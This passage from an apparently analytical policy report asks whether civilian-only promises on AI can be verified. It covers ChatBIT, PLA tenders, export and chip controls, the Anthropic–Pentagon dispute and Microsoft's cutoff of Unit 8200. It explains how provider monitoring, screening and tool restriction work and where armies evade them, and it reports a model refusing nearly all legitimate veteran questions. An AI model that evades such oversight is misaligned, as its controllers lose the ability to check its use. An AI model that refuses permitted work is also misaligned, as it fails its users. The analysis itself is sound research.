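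These tests show that fine-tuning gave the model some military knowledge, but not that it helped anyone do military work. An officer could have found the same information about the laboratory in an encyclopaedia. The paper did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service, and it described strategic planning and command decisions as uses to explore later. Cheung also found studies at two Chinese arms makers. At the aircraft maker AVIC, researchers used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings in a simulation and improved the reward score by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. Cheung concludes that such work is improving China's defence capabilities, but a set of research papers cannot support that conclusion.

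Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at the company, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most models' training data. The comparison is misleading because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, and Meta had already paid for the pretraining. As Pomfret and Pang point out, the company had few ways to enforce its terms once the model was public, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would probably have achieved little.

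### Meta's exception for the US military

In November 2024, the month the ChatBIT story appeared, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* identifies Scale AI's version as Defense Llama. MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies* reports that Meta later extended the offer to allied governments, including those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and mentions a US Army pilot project to speed up routine repairs.

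Both the United States and China use open models for military purposes. EdgeRunner's military model, for example, began as an open-weight model from OpenAI. But Meta had permitted the American military, but not the Chinese, to use its models.

A licence is a promise to the company that owns the model, and the company can release anyone from it. A foreign government reassured by Llama's military ban would have lost that assurance in a single announcement, with no right to object. Similarly, if a developer in State A published a model for civilian use only, State A's army could ask the developer for an exception. State B would not be a party to the licence and might never learn of the exception.

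### Chinese military tenders

PLA units publish many of their requests for bids, so researchers can see some of what they want to buy. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for tighter limits on chip exports in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They drew on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the previous three years, including requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other commercial developers, and hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware.

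| Date | What a PLA unit requested | Model or chip named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time | Nvidia V100 or A100 chips |
| March 2025 | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and other large models |
| May 2025 | Sixteen chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | Nvidia H100 chips, DeepSeek-70B, Alibaba's Qwen-32B |
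| July 2025 | A server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system" | Nvidia H20 chips |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in about six months of 2025. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 such documents would be one notice in 45,000. That share is a poor measure of how much the PLA relies on DeepSeek, because one contract for a command system may matter more than thousands for food and furniture.

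A tender shows that a unit publicly sought something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked, or that anyone used it in an operation. A contract award is better evidence, and the Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA. A senior engineer at an AVIC aircraft design institute also said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Some Chinese military researchers, however, reported that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and that the tests had used too few samples.

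McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate the scale of the PLA's use of US-designed chips from the documents. A count of public tenders can be too high because it includes purchases that fell through, or too low because it leaves out secret ones.

Neither study identifies a licence term that the purchases of Chinese models would have broken, and the tenders don't show how often anyone breaks a civilian-only promise. They are evidence that an army buys the same models as industry, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view that AI is highly integrated.

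### How far export control law reaches

A government has stronger means of enforcement than a software company, because it can prosecute exporters who ship controlled items without a licence. In 2026 SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined when export controls apply to AI models, training data and algorithms. This depends mostly on two phrases in the international control lists. Software needs a licence if a list names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item such as a weapon. Technical information, which could include training data or a finished model, needs one if it is "required" for the controlled item to perform as it does.

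A general-purpose model rarely meets either test. Basic learning algorithms have too many uses to count as required for any one of them. Training data can reveal more about a model's intended use, because people choose and label it for a purpose, and arms makers often commission their own. So the law is more likely to cover a model like ChatBIT than the Llama model it came from.

Export controls mostly don't cover published models. The control lists generally exempt software and information "in the public domain", so a developer can avoid needing a licence by making a model available to everyone, including foreign armies. Governments can also use catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items because of their destination. But the international standard for these covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. China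 is not under one, so a state that wants to stop AI exports for military use there has to rely on stricter national rules.

Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. A model crosses a border as a file, and SIPRI notes that authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove the transfer. SIPRI suggests that states agree on which uses of AI should trigger controls, with fully autonomous weapons as a possible example.

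The United States briefly went further in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule put a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not on open-weight models such as Llama. BIS never enforced the framework, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026.

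### How a chip buyer promises civilian use

Chips are easier to control than models because customs officers can stop a physical shipment. The exporter usually applies for a licence and tells the government who will receive the goods and what they will be used for. To support the application, the buyer signs a statement, often called an end-use certificate, promising not to use the goods for a forbidden purpose or pass them to a forbidden user.

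Governments then check some of these promises. The Commerce Department's inspector general explains that a pre-licence check establishes before shipment that the buyer is genuine (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). After shipment, specialists at BIS search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deliveries. Export control officers then make visits, called post-shipment verifications, to see whether the buyer is complying.

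For advanced AI chips going to China, the conditions are in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This rule took effect in January 2026 and covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, and now considers each application if the exporter certifies several things:

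- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, and no such user will get remote access to them.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, and the exporter has listed any remote users from China and seven other places.
- A buyer that rents out computing will not give a military user remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips, or pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
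- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment, if only by sampling.
- The computing power exported to China and Macau will be at most half of what the same product has supplied to customers in the United States.

The laboratory test is the most rigorous of these checks, but it measures the chips' speed and cannot show who will use them. The exporter depends largely on the buyer to say who the users will be. BIS promises to confirm relevant details by "any methods it deems appropriate", but *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* objects that the rule does not explain how BIS could reliably check a Chinese customer's claims.

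The condition on trained algorithms is unusual because it extends a civilian-only promise from the chip to the models trained on it. That promise would be hard to keep. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Alibaba publishes open-weight models, and the PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in May 2025 planned to run one of them. That model predates the H200 licences, so the request did not breach them. But if Alibaba trained a new model on licensed chips and published the weights, any PLA unit could download it. Read literally, the rule would forbid publication without permission from BIS, which would first have to find out which chips the model was trained on.

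Shipments have since stopped for other reasons. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not say why. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The US government may have been less of an obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

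### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of hosted software that foreign users could not download.

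The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already does this has 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what to show shoppers.

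Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so reaching the threshold would take more than 570 of them.

The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. US-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule restores an earlier licence requirement for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. A data centre in the Gulf therefore needs licensed chips, and it needs further permission to serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

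BIS justifies the rule partly by the military uses of advanced AI, but the rule sorts data centres' customers by nationality and by how much computing they use, not by whether they are military or civilian. A data centre can find out both more easily than what its customers are doing. A Chinese hospital group that rented several thousand H200s would exceed the threshold, while a PLA laboratory that rented sixteen through an intermediary would not, although the older ban on military users might still apply if anyone discovered who it was. The regulator has given up part of the civilian trade because it could not isolate the military part, which is roughly what one would expect when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

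### How often officials check

Post-shipment visits reach very few exports. According to the Commerce Department's inspector general, export control officers verify less than 1% of US exports to China and Hong Kong each year. There were just over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the findings in a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to the same findings, which would mean about 130 checks each. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024. Its funding had roughly doubled since 2013, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found that it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

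The results of checks are published less often than the number of visits. The Commerce Department OIG (May 2026) audited checks meant to keep goods from reaching Russia and Belarus. It found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments to check, documented and rated the results, and completed enforcement against suspected violators. If the ratings are unreliable, any pass rate calculated from them is too.

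Some critics think the problem starts earlier, when licences are approved. Export Compliance Daily (2025) cites a 2023 report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which said that BIS approved most requests to send controlled dual-use technology to Chinese companies, even though those companies were likely to break their promises not to share it with the defence sector. According to congress.wiki's summary, a law passed in 2025 requires annual reports to Congress on licences and end-use checks for certain buyers. These reports could eventually provide better figures.

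The State Department checks arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that just under a third of the cases the programme closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable. That figure covers only the cases officials chose to examine. If they choose risky ones, as BIS does, the unfavourable rate for all exports should be lower.

Such a figure does not show how much lower the true rate is. Suppose that inspectors visit 1% of chip deliveries and find a violation in 30% of those. They then know of violations in 0.3% of all deliveries. The true rate is 0.3% if every unvisited buyer is honest and 99.3% if every one is cheating. Neither extreme is plausible, but the inspections alone rule out little in between. Visiting even a small number of deliveries at random would give a far better estimate than visiting the same number of suspicious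 ones, though it would probably catch fewer cheats.

### Chips that report where they are

Some US legislators want to automate part of the inspectors' work. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location and to report any chips found somewhere they are not authorized to be.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signature shows that the right chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has extracted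 its key.

Such a system could cover every chip instead of fewer than one in a hundred, and would help detect smuggling. It would help much less in verifying a promise of civilian-only use, because an army unit can rent a chip without moving it. Detecting such a rental would take something closer to a chip that reports its workload.

### How violations come to light

Journalists and analysts learned of ChatBIT from a paper in which its makers named Llama as its base, not from an inspection. Researchers know about the PLA's interest in DeepSeek because military units advertise for suppliers. Both kinds of evidence depend on the openness of the people under suspicion, who at the time had little reason to hide what they were doing.

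State B could use records like these to disprove a declaration with a single authentic contract for military use of A's supposedly civilian model. But B couldn't calculate how common such uses are, because it wouldn't know what share of them becomes public. An agreement might make the evidence worse. Once A had promised civilian use, its army would have a reason to stop publishing such papers and to buy in secret, so the number of known cases would fall whether or not A was keeping its word.

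## What became of limits on hosted models, their tools and their customers

Meta could not take Llama back from the researchers who built ChatBIT. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers has more control, because customers have to send it every request and it can stop answering them. This works reasonably well against an unknown individual customer but less well against an army, as shown by two recent cases involving Anthropic's Claude in the US military and Microsoft's cloud services in Israel.

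### What a provider controls

Before selling access, a provider can ask for a name, a payment method, a country and, for its strongest models, proof of what the customer does. The customer agrees to usage rules that list forbidden purposes. A classifier can score each request for signs of a forbidden purpose, and the provider's software can block the request or alert staff. The provider decides which tools and data the model can reach. It also keeps logs, where staff may notice a pattern that no single request would reveal, and it can close a customer's account.

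Screening requests by content can obstruct honest customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. Anthropic could relax the restriction because it knew which customer was sending the prompts.

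Providers often know less than that. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Claude personally and says it does in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether any of this was government work, and Anthropic would see only an ordinary subscriber. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special government version of Claude through partner companies' platforms, so Anthropic was one step removed even from a very large customer that was open about being military.

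The power to cut access also depends on who operates the computers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives dates after which requests to an old model fail, but those dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the versions of Claude they run. Under this routine commercial arrangement, Anthropic would have to ask Amazon or Google to cut off a customer, though both might well agree.

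### Tool restriction in a freight company

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to look anything up or carry anything out. Tool restriction is a limit on that software. Suppose that a freight company uses a hosted model to plan deliveries:

1. The system's developer lists the tools that the model may use. Here there are three, which read the order book, read the list of available lorries, and save a draft timetable.
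2. A dispatcher asks for Tuesday's timetable. The model responds with a request to use a tool, such as "read the orders for Tuesday".
3. Ordinary software checks the request. It refuses if the tool is not on the list or the data belong to another company.
4. If the request passes, the software runs the tool, records that it did so, and gives the result to the model as text.
5. The model asks for more data until it can draft the timetable, which the dispatcher approves or corrects.

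Nobody has connected this model to a live map, a camera or a weapon, so it could write an order to fire, but no program would carry it out. The check in the third step is ordinary code that does not rely on the model's judgement, so it blocks a forbidden tool even if a user gets the model to request it. State B's engineers could also read that code, unlike a model's weights.

The restriction does much less to stop the model from giving advice. Suppose an army supply officer wants the same system to plan ammunition deliveries between six depots. The model has no map, but six depots make only 15 pairs, so the officer can type in 15 driving times and get a usable timetable. Denying the model a sensor feed is a greater handicap. A drone's camera may record 30 images a second, and nobody could describe them quickly enough for the model to follow a moving vehicle. Tool restriction therefore hinders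 an army most in fast, continuous work such as tracking targets, and least in the planning that takes up much of a headquarters' time.

Even that protection depends on the provider running all the software. Many business customers connect a hosted model to their own programs. These customers choose the tools, and the third step takes place on their computers. The provider may see the requests and replies, but not what the customer's program does with them.

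Software written by a model can keep working long after the customer has stopped using the model. Wiley Connect's *ICYMI* reports that, during Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, government lawyers said a ban on Claude would not stop a defence contractor from using it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid this separately, but the ban itself, which the government justified by the danger of sabotage, covered the model and not the code it wrote.

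If State A offered limits on an AI system's tools as proof of civilian use, State B could inspect the list of tools and the cables leaving the building. But A could change the list minutes after the inspectors left, so B would need continuing evidence of which software was running. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its software, might provide that evidence.

### A separate copy for the government

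Anthropic built Claude Gov, a separate version of its model, for national security customers. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from those of the commercial version.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
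| Usage rules | Standard policy | Fewer restrictions, with foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations allowed |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic or a cloud partner operates it | Anthropic cannot see prompts, alter the model or shut it down |

On a classified network, the provider has largely finished its part once it delivers the model. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it, partly with prompts that imitate real work, before the Pentagon approves it for use. After that, the weights stay the same. Anthropic cannot send a small update, as with ordinary software, and has to train and deliver a new model, which goes through the same tests.

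A hosted model in this position is much like a downloaded one. The court called the usage rules "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told an appeals court that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model. Anthropic could sue over a breach, if it learned of one, or decline to supply the next model.

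Anthropic had a legal interest in stressing that it was powerless, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the government eventually stopped disputing this claim. On 17 March 2026 a Pentagon official said in a declaration that Anthropic was likely to alter or shut off Claude around the time of a military operation. By 24 March his next declaration discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude.

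Anthropic could see little of how its tools were used. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg News asked about an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether the US military had used the company's tools in it.

A provider can still learn something from staff who work with the military. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept sued for records of these agreements and obtained more than 400 pages. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the military. They could receive test data and mission briefings, and their engineers would join the Pentagon in simulated exercises. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, allows company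 engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands.

Those engineers may know far more about how the military uses the model than they could learn from any log. Secrecy rules would presumably prevent them from telling a foreign government, and perhaps most of their own colleagues. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received from Google and xAI, but these did not include the two companies' agreements for classified networks.

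Separate deployments have the same weakness as India's separation of its civil and military reactors, which is that inspectors see only the civil side. A second copy of State A's model could be running on a military network that even the model's developer could not see.

### Two uses that Anthropic wanted to forbid

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a provider trying to limit what its own government does with a model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was not trying to restrict it to civilian use. Its rules for the Pentagon had always barred two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

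In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. Anthropic said these judgements came from its knowledge of its own models, and that it had never objected to particular military operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

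The Pentagon's main argument was that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the government, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over them. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Any commander would find that hard to accept in the middle of an attack. Michael also complained that someone at Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

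Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the Pentagon's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. This is a fair argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for treating the first as a saboteur, as Hegseth did next.

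On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said the Defense Production Act could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

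### The August and September rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the designation under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond, and had failed to follow the law's procedures. The written justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

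The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the second law, declined in April to suspend that designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Nobody at Anthropic could shut down a deployed model, but a refusal learned in training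 could have a similar effect without anyone intervening.

Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and might ask the full appeals court to review it. The two rulings left one designation void and the other in force. Anthropic can still sell to other parts of the government. *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company's government product became generally available in October.

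Neither court was asked to make the Pentagon obey Anthropic's limits, so the rulings matter less for civilian-only promises than the attention they received might suggest. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the same in its opening lines. If Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, it will establish that the government may not punish a company for insisting on a limit, but the government could still buy from other companies.

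### How the Pentagon bought around the limits

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, the date of Anthropic's deadline. In late April Google agreed to "all lawful use" of Gemini on classified systems. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google's contract is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 1 May that the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight, adding Oracle. One of the companies is Reflection, where Proud and Fram ran their unlearning experiments.

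Smaller companies benefited too. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that defence AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

The Pentagon does not seem to have lost much quality by replacing Claude. In September Michael told reporters that users of the military's Maven system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. This is weak evidence about the models, because he was defending his own policy and gave no measurements. He also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. His remarks are good evidence about his bargaining position, though, because a customer with several suppliers can refuse any one supplier's terms.

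OpenAI says that its agreement contains limits against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, these limits cover at least as much as Anthropic had asked for. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording permits whatever the government considers legal. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the language. Carson helped found a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the full contract.

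The Pentagon also wanted a model that would refuse less, which is understandable given that GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the questions that army veterans wrote for FitzGerald and colleagues. One contract document released to The Intercept defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon agrees that the phrase is in no active contract.

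Whichever version is correct, the negotiation concerned a setting that a provider can change for a favoured customer. Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had earlier agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems. This is another reason why State B would learn little about the version that A's army used if it tested only a public model.

Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service came much closer to a civilian-only promise, banning "military and warfare" uses outright. Google dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Each company made and withdrew its promise on its own, as Meta did when it opened Llama to the US military.

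### Seven months to remove Claude

After Hegseth banned Claude, the Pentagon had to find out where it was being used. Contractors had built the model into many systems, including Maven, a platform that sorts and analyses intelligence and is run by the software company Palantir. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network.

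The Pentagon missed its deadline to stop using Claude. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It attributes the delay, which it puts at about two months, to the number of systems that contained Claude, though 5 October was only about five weeks after the deadline. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at more than a month and says nobody explained it.

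These accounts do not settle whether Maven still contained Claude after the deadline. 정 relays a BBC report that Maven had used Claude and that the removal as a whole was late. Michael's statement implies that the late systems were others. Both could be true, and an outsider cannot check. Maven can look the same even to the analyst using it, whichever company's model it runs on.

The Pentagon needed just over seven months from the day of the ban to remove the model, even though it owned the systems, could give orders to its staff and contractors, and wanted the model gone. As the inspecting state, State B would have to find a prohibited model in systems it did not own, without authority over the people running them, and its host might want it to fail.

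The delay also meant that the military kept using Claude during a war. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran in March, including for "target identification". This did not breach the ban, which allowed for a phase-out. But a public announcement that an army is giving up a model is weak evidence that the army has already stopped using it.

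### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's decision to cut off part of the Israeli military is the clearest case of a provider enforcing a limit against an army. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under an arrangement dating from 2022. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

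Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the *Guardian* story, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

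Smith said that the reviewers had not read the customer's data, which Microsoft's privacy commitments protect. They used the company's own business records, including evidence of the ministry's storage consumption in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. So a provider can learn something useful without reading a customer's files. But this works better for some uses than others, since an intelligence agency that stores thousands of terabytes of audio runs up a noticeably large bill, while a supply corps that asks a language model for a timetable does not.

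The limit worked late and only in part. The Israeli military unit had used the service for about three years, and Microsoft cut it off after journalists had published what their sources told them. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources expected the recordings to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to supply other parts of the Israeli military.

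Microsoft's case differed from Anthropic's mostly because of who ran the computers. Microsoft operated the data centres that Unit 8200 was using, so it could search billing records and switch off services. Anthropic had delivered its model to someone else's network and could do neither. Microsoft was also an American company acting against a foreign army, so Israeli officials could not threaten it with the US Defense Production Act.

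### Whom these limits can stop

Provider-side limits are most useful against people who need the provider's computers and have no government behind them. They can stop a small armed group from opening an account under its own name, or at least force it to use intermediaries. They can also stop a foreign army from becoming a regular, large-scale customer, partly because the provider's own government usually wants to prevent that too. Smaller purchases are harder to catch. A PLA unit, for example, might rent a few chips through a third party.

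The provider's own government, by contrast, can threaten to compel the company, as Hegseth did, run the model on a network where the company can't see how it is used, or buy from a competitor. For a limit to hold across a market, every capable supplier has to keep to it. If eight suppliers each independently had a 90% chance of refusing an army, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 43%. That figure is probably too high, because real companies watch one another and the price an army will pay rises as others refuse.

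State B therefore has little reason to rely on a promise from a company in State A. As with Meta's licence, B would have no say if the terms changed. It may not even be able to find out what the contract says. When The Intercept asked about the clause on refusal rates, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it came from the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days afterwards said it did not. The correct document was to follow, but no date was given.

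B did learn a great deal from the Anthropic dispute, because public court filings revealed which uses the company had forbidden, what it could see, and how the military tested its models. But those disclosures depended on a company willing to sue its own government and on courts that publish their records. B could expect to learn much less from a state where companies do not sue the defence ministry. The disclosures also came months after the decisions they described, which may be too late to respond to a military build-up.

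A law that barred A's armed forces from using commercial models would be harder to drop quietly than a contract. Axios reported in April that the US Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI. B would still need a way to check whether A's armed forces obeyed such a law.

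## What arms control achieved with other dual-use technologies

A treaty would give State B more assurance than a company's contract or State A's own law, because A would make its promise to B and could agree to admit B's inspectors. Governments have made such treaties covering missiles, bombers, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, and several worked for decades. They worked largely because inspectors could measure or count physical things, and because undoing a restriction usually took longer than the gap between inspections.

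### One warhead or three

Hickey drew remedies for AI from the INF Treaty, a US-Soviet missile treaty of 1987. The treaty covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Inspectors therefore had to identify only a missile's type, not its purpose.

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 km put it outside the treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. Because the SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, American negotiators feared that some canisters might hide SS-20s. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of an official American history, inspectors could tell the missiles apart by detecting fast neutrons from outside the canister. The SS-25 had one nuclear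 warhead and the SS-20 had three, so their neutron patterns differed.

In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each kind and took benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot. On later visits the inspectors measured every canister while both sides recorded the data. A missile counted as permitted if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

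The random choice protected the United States against a trick the detector might miss. Suppose a base had nine canisters and one held an SS-20 with disguised readings. Opening one canister at random would find it 11% of the time, and doing so on ten visits would find it at least once 69% of the time.

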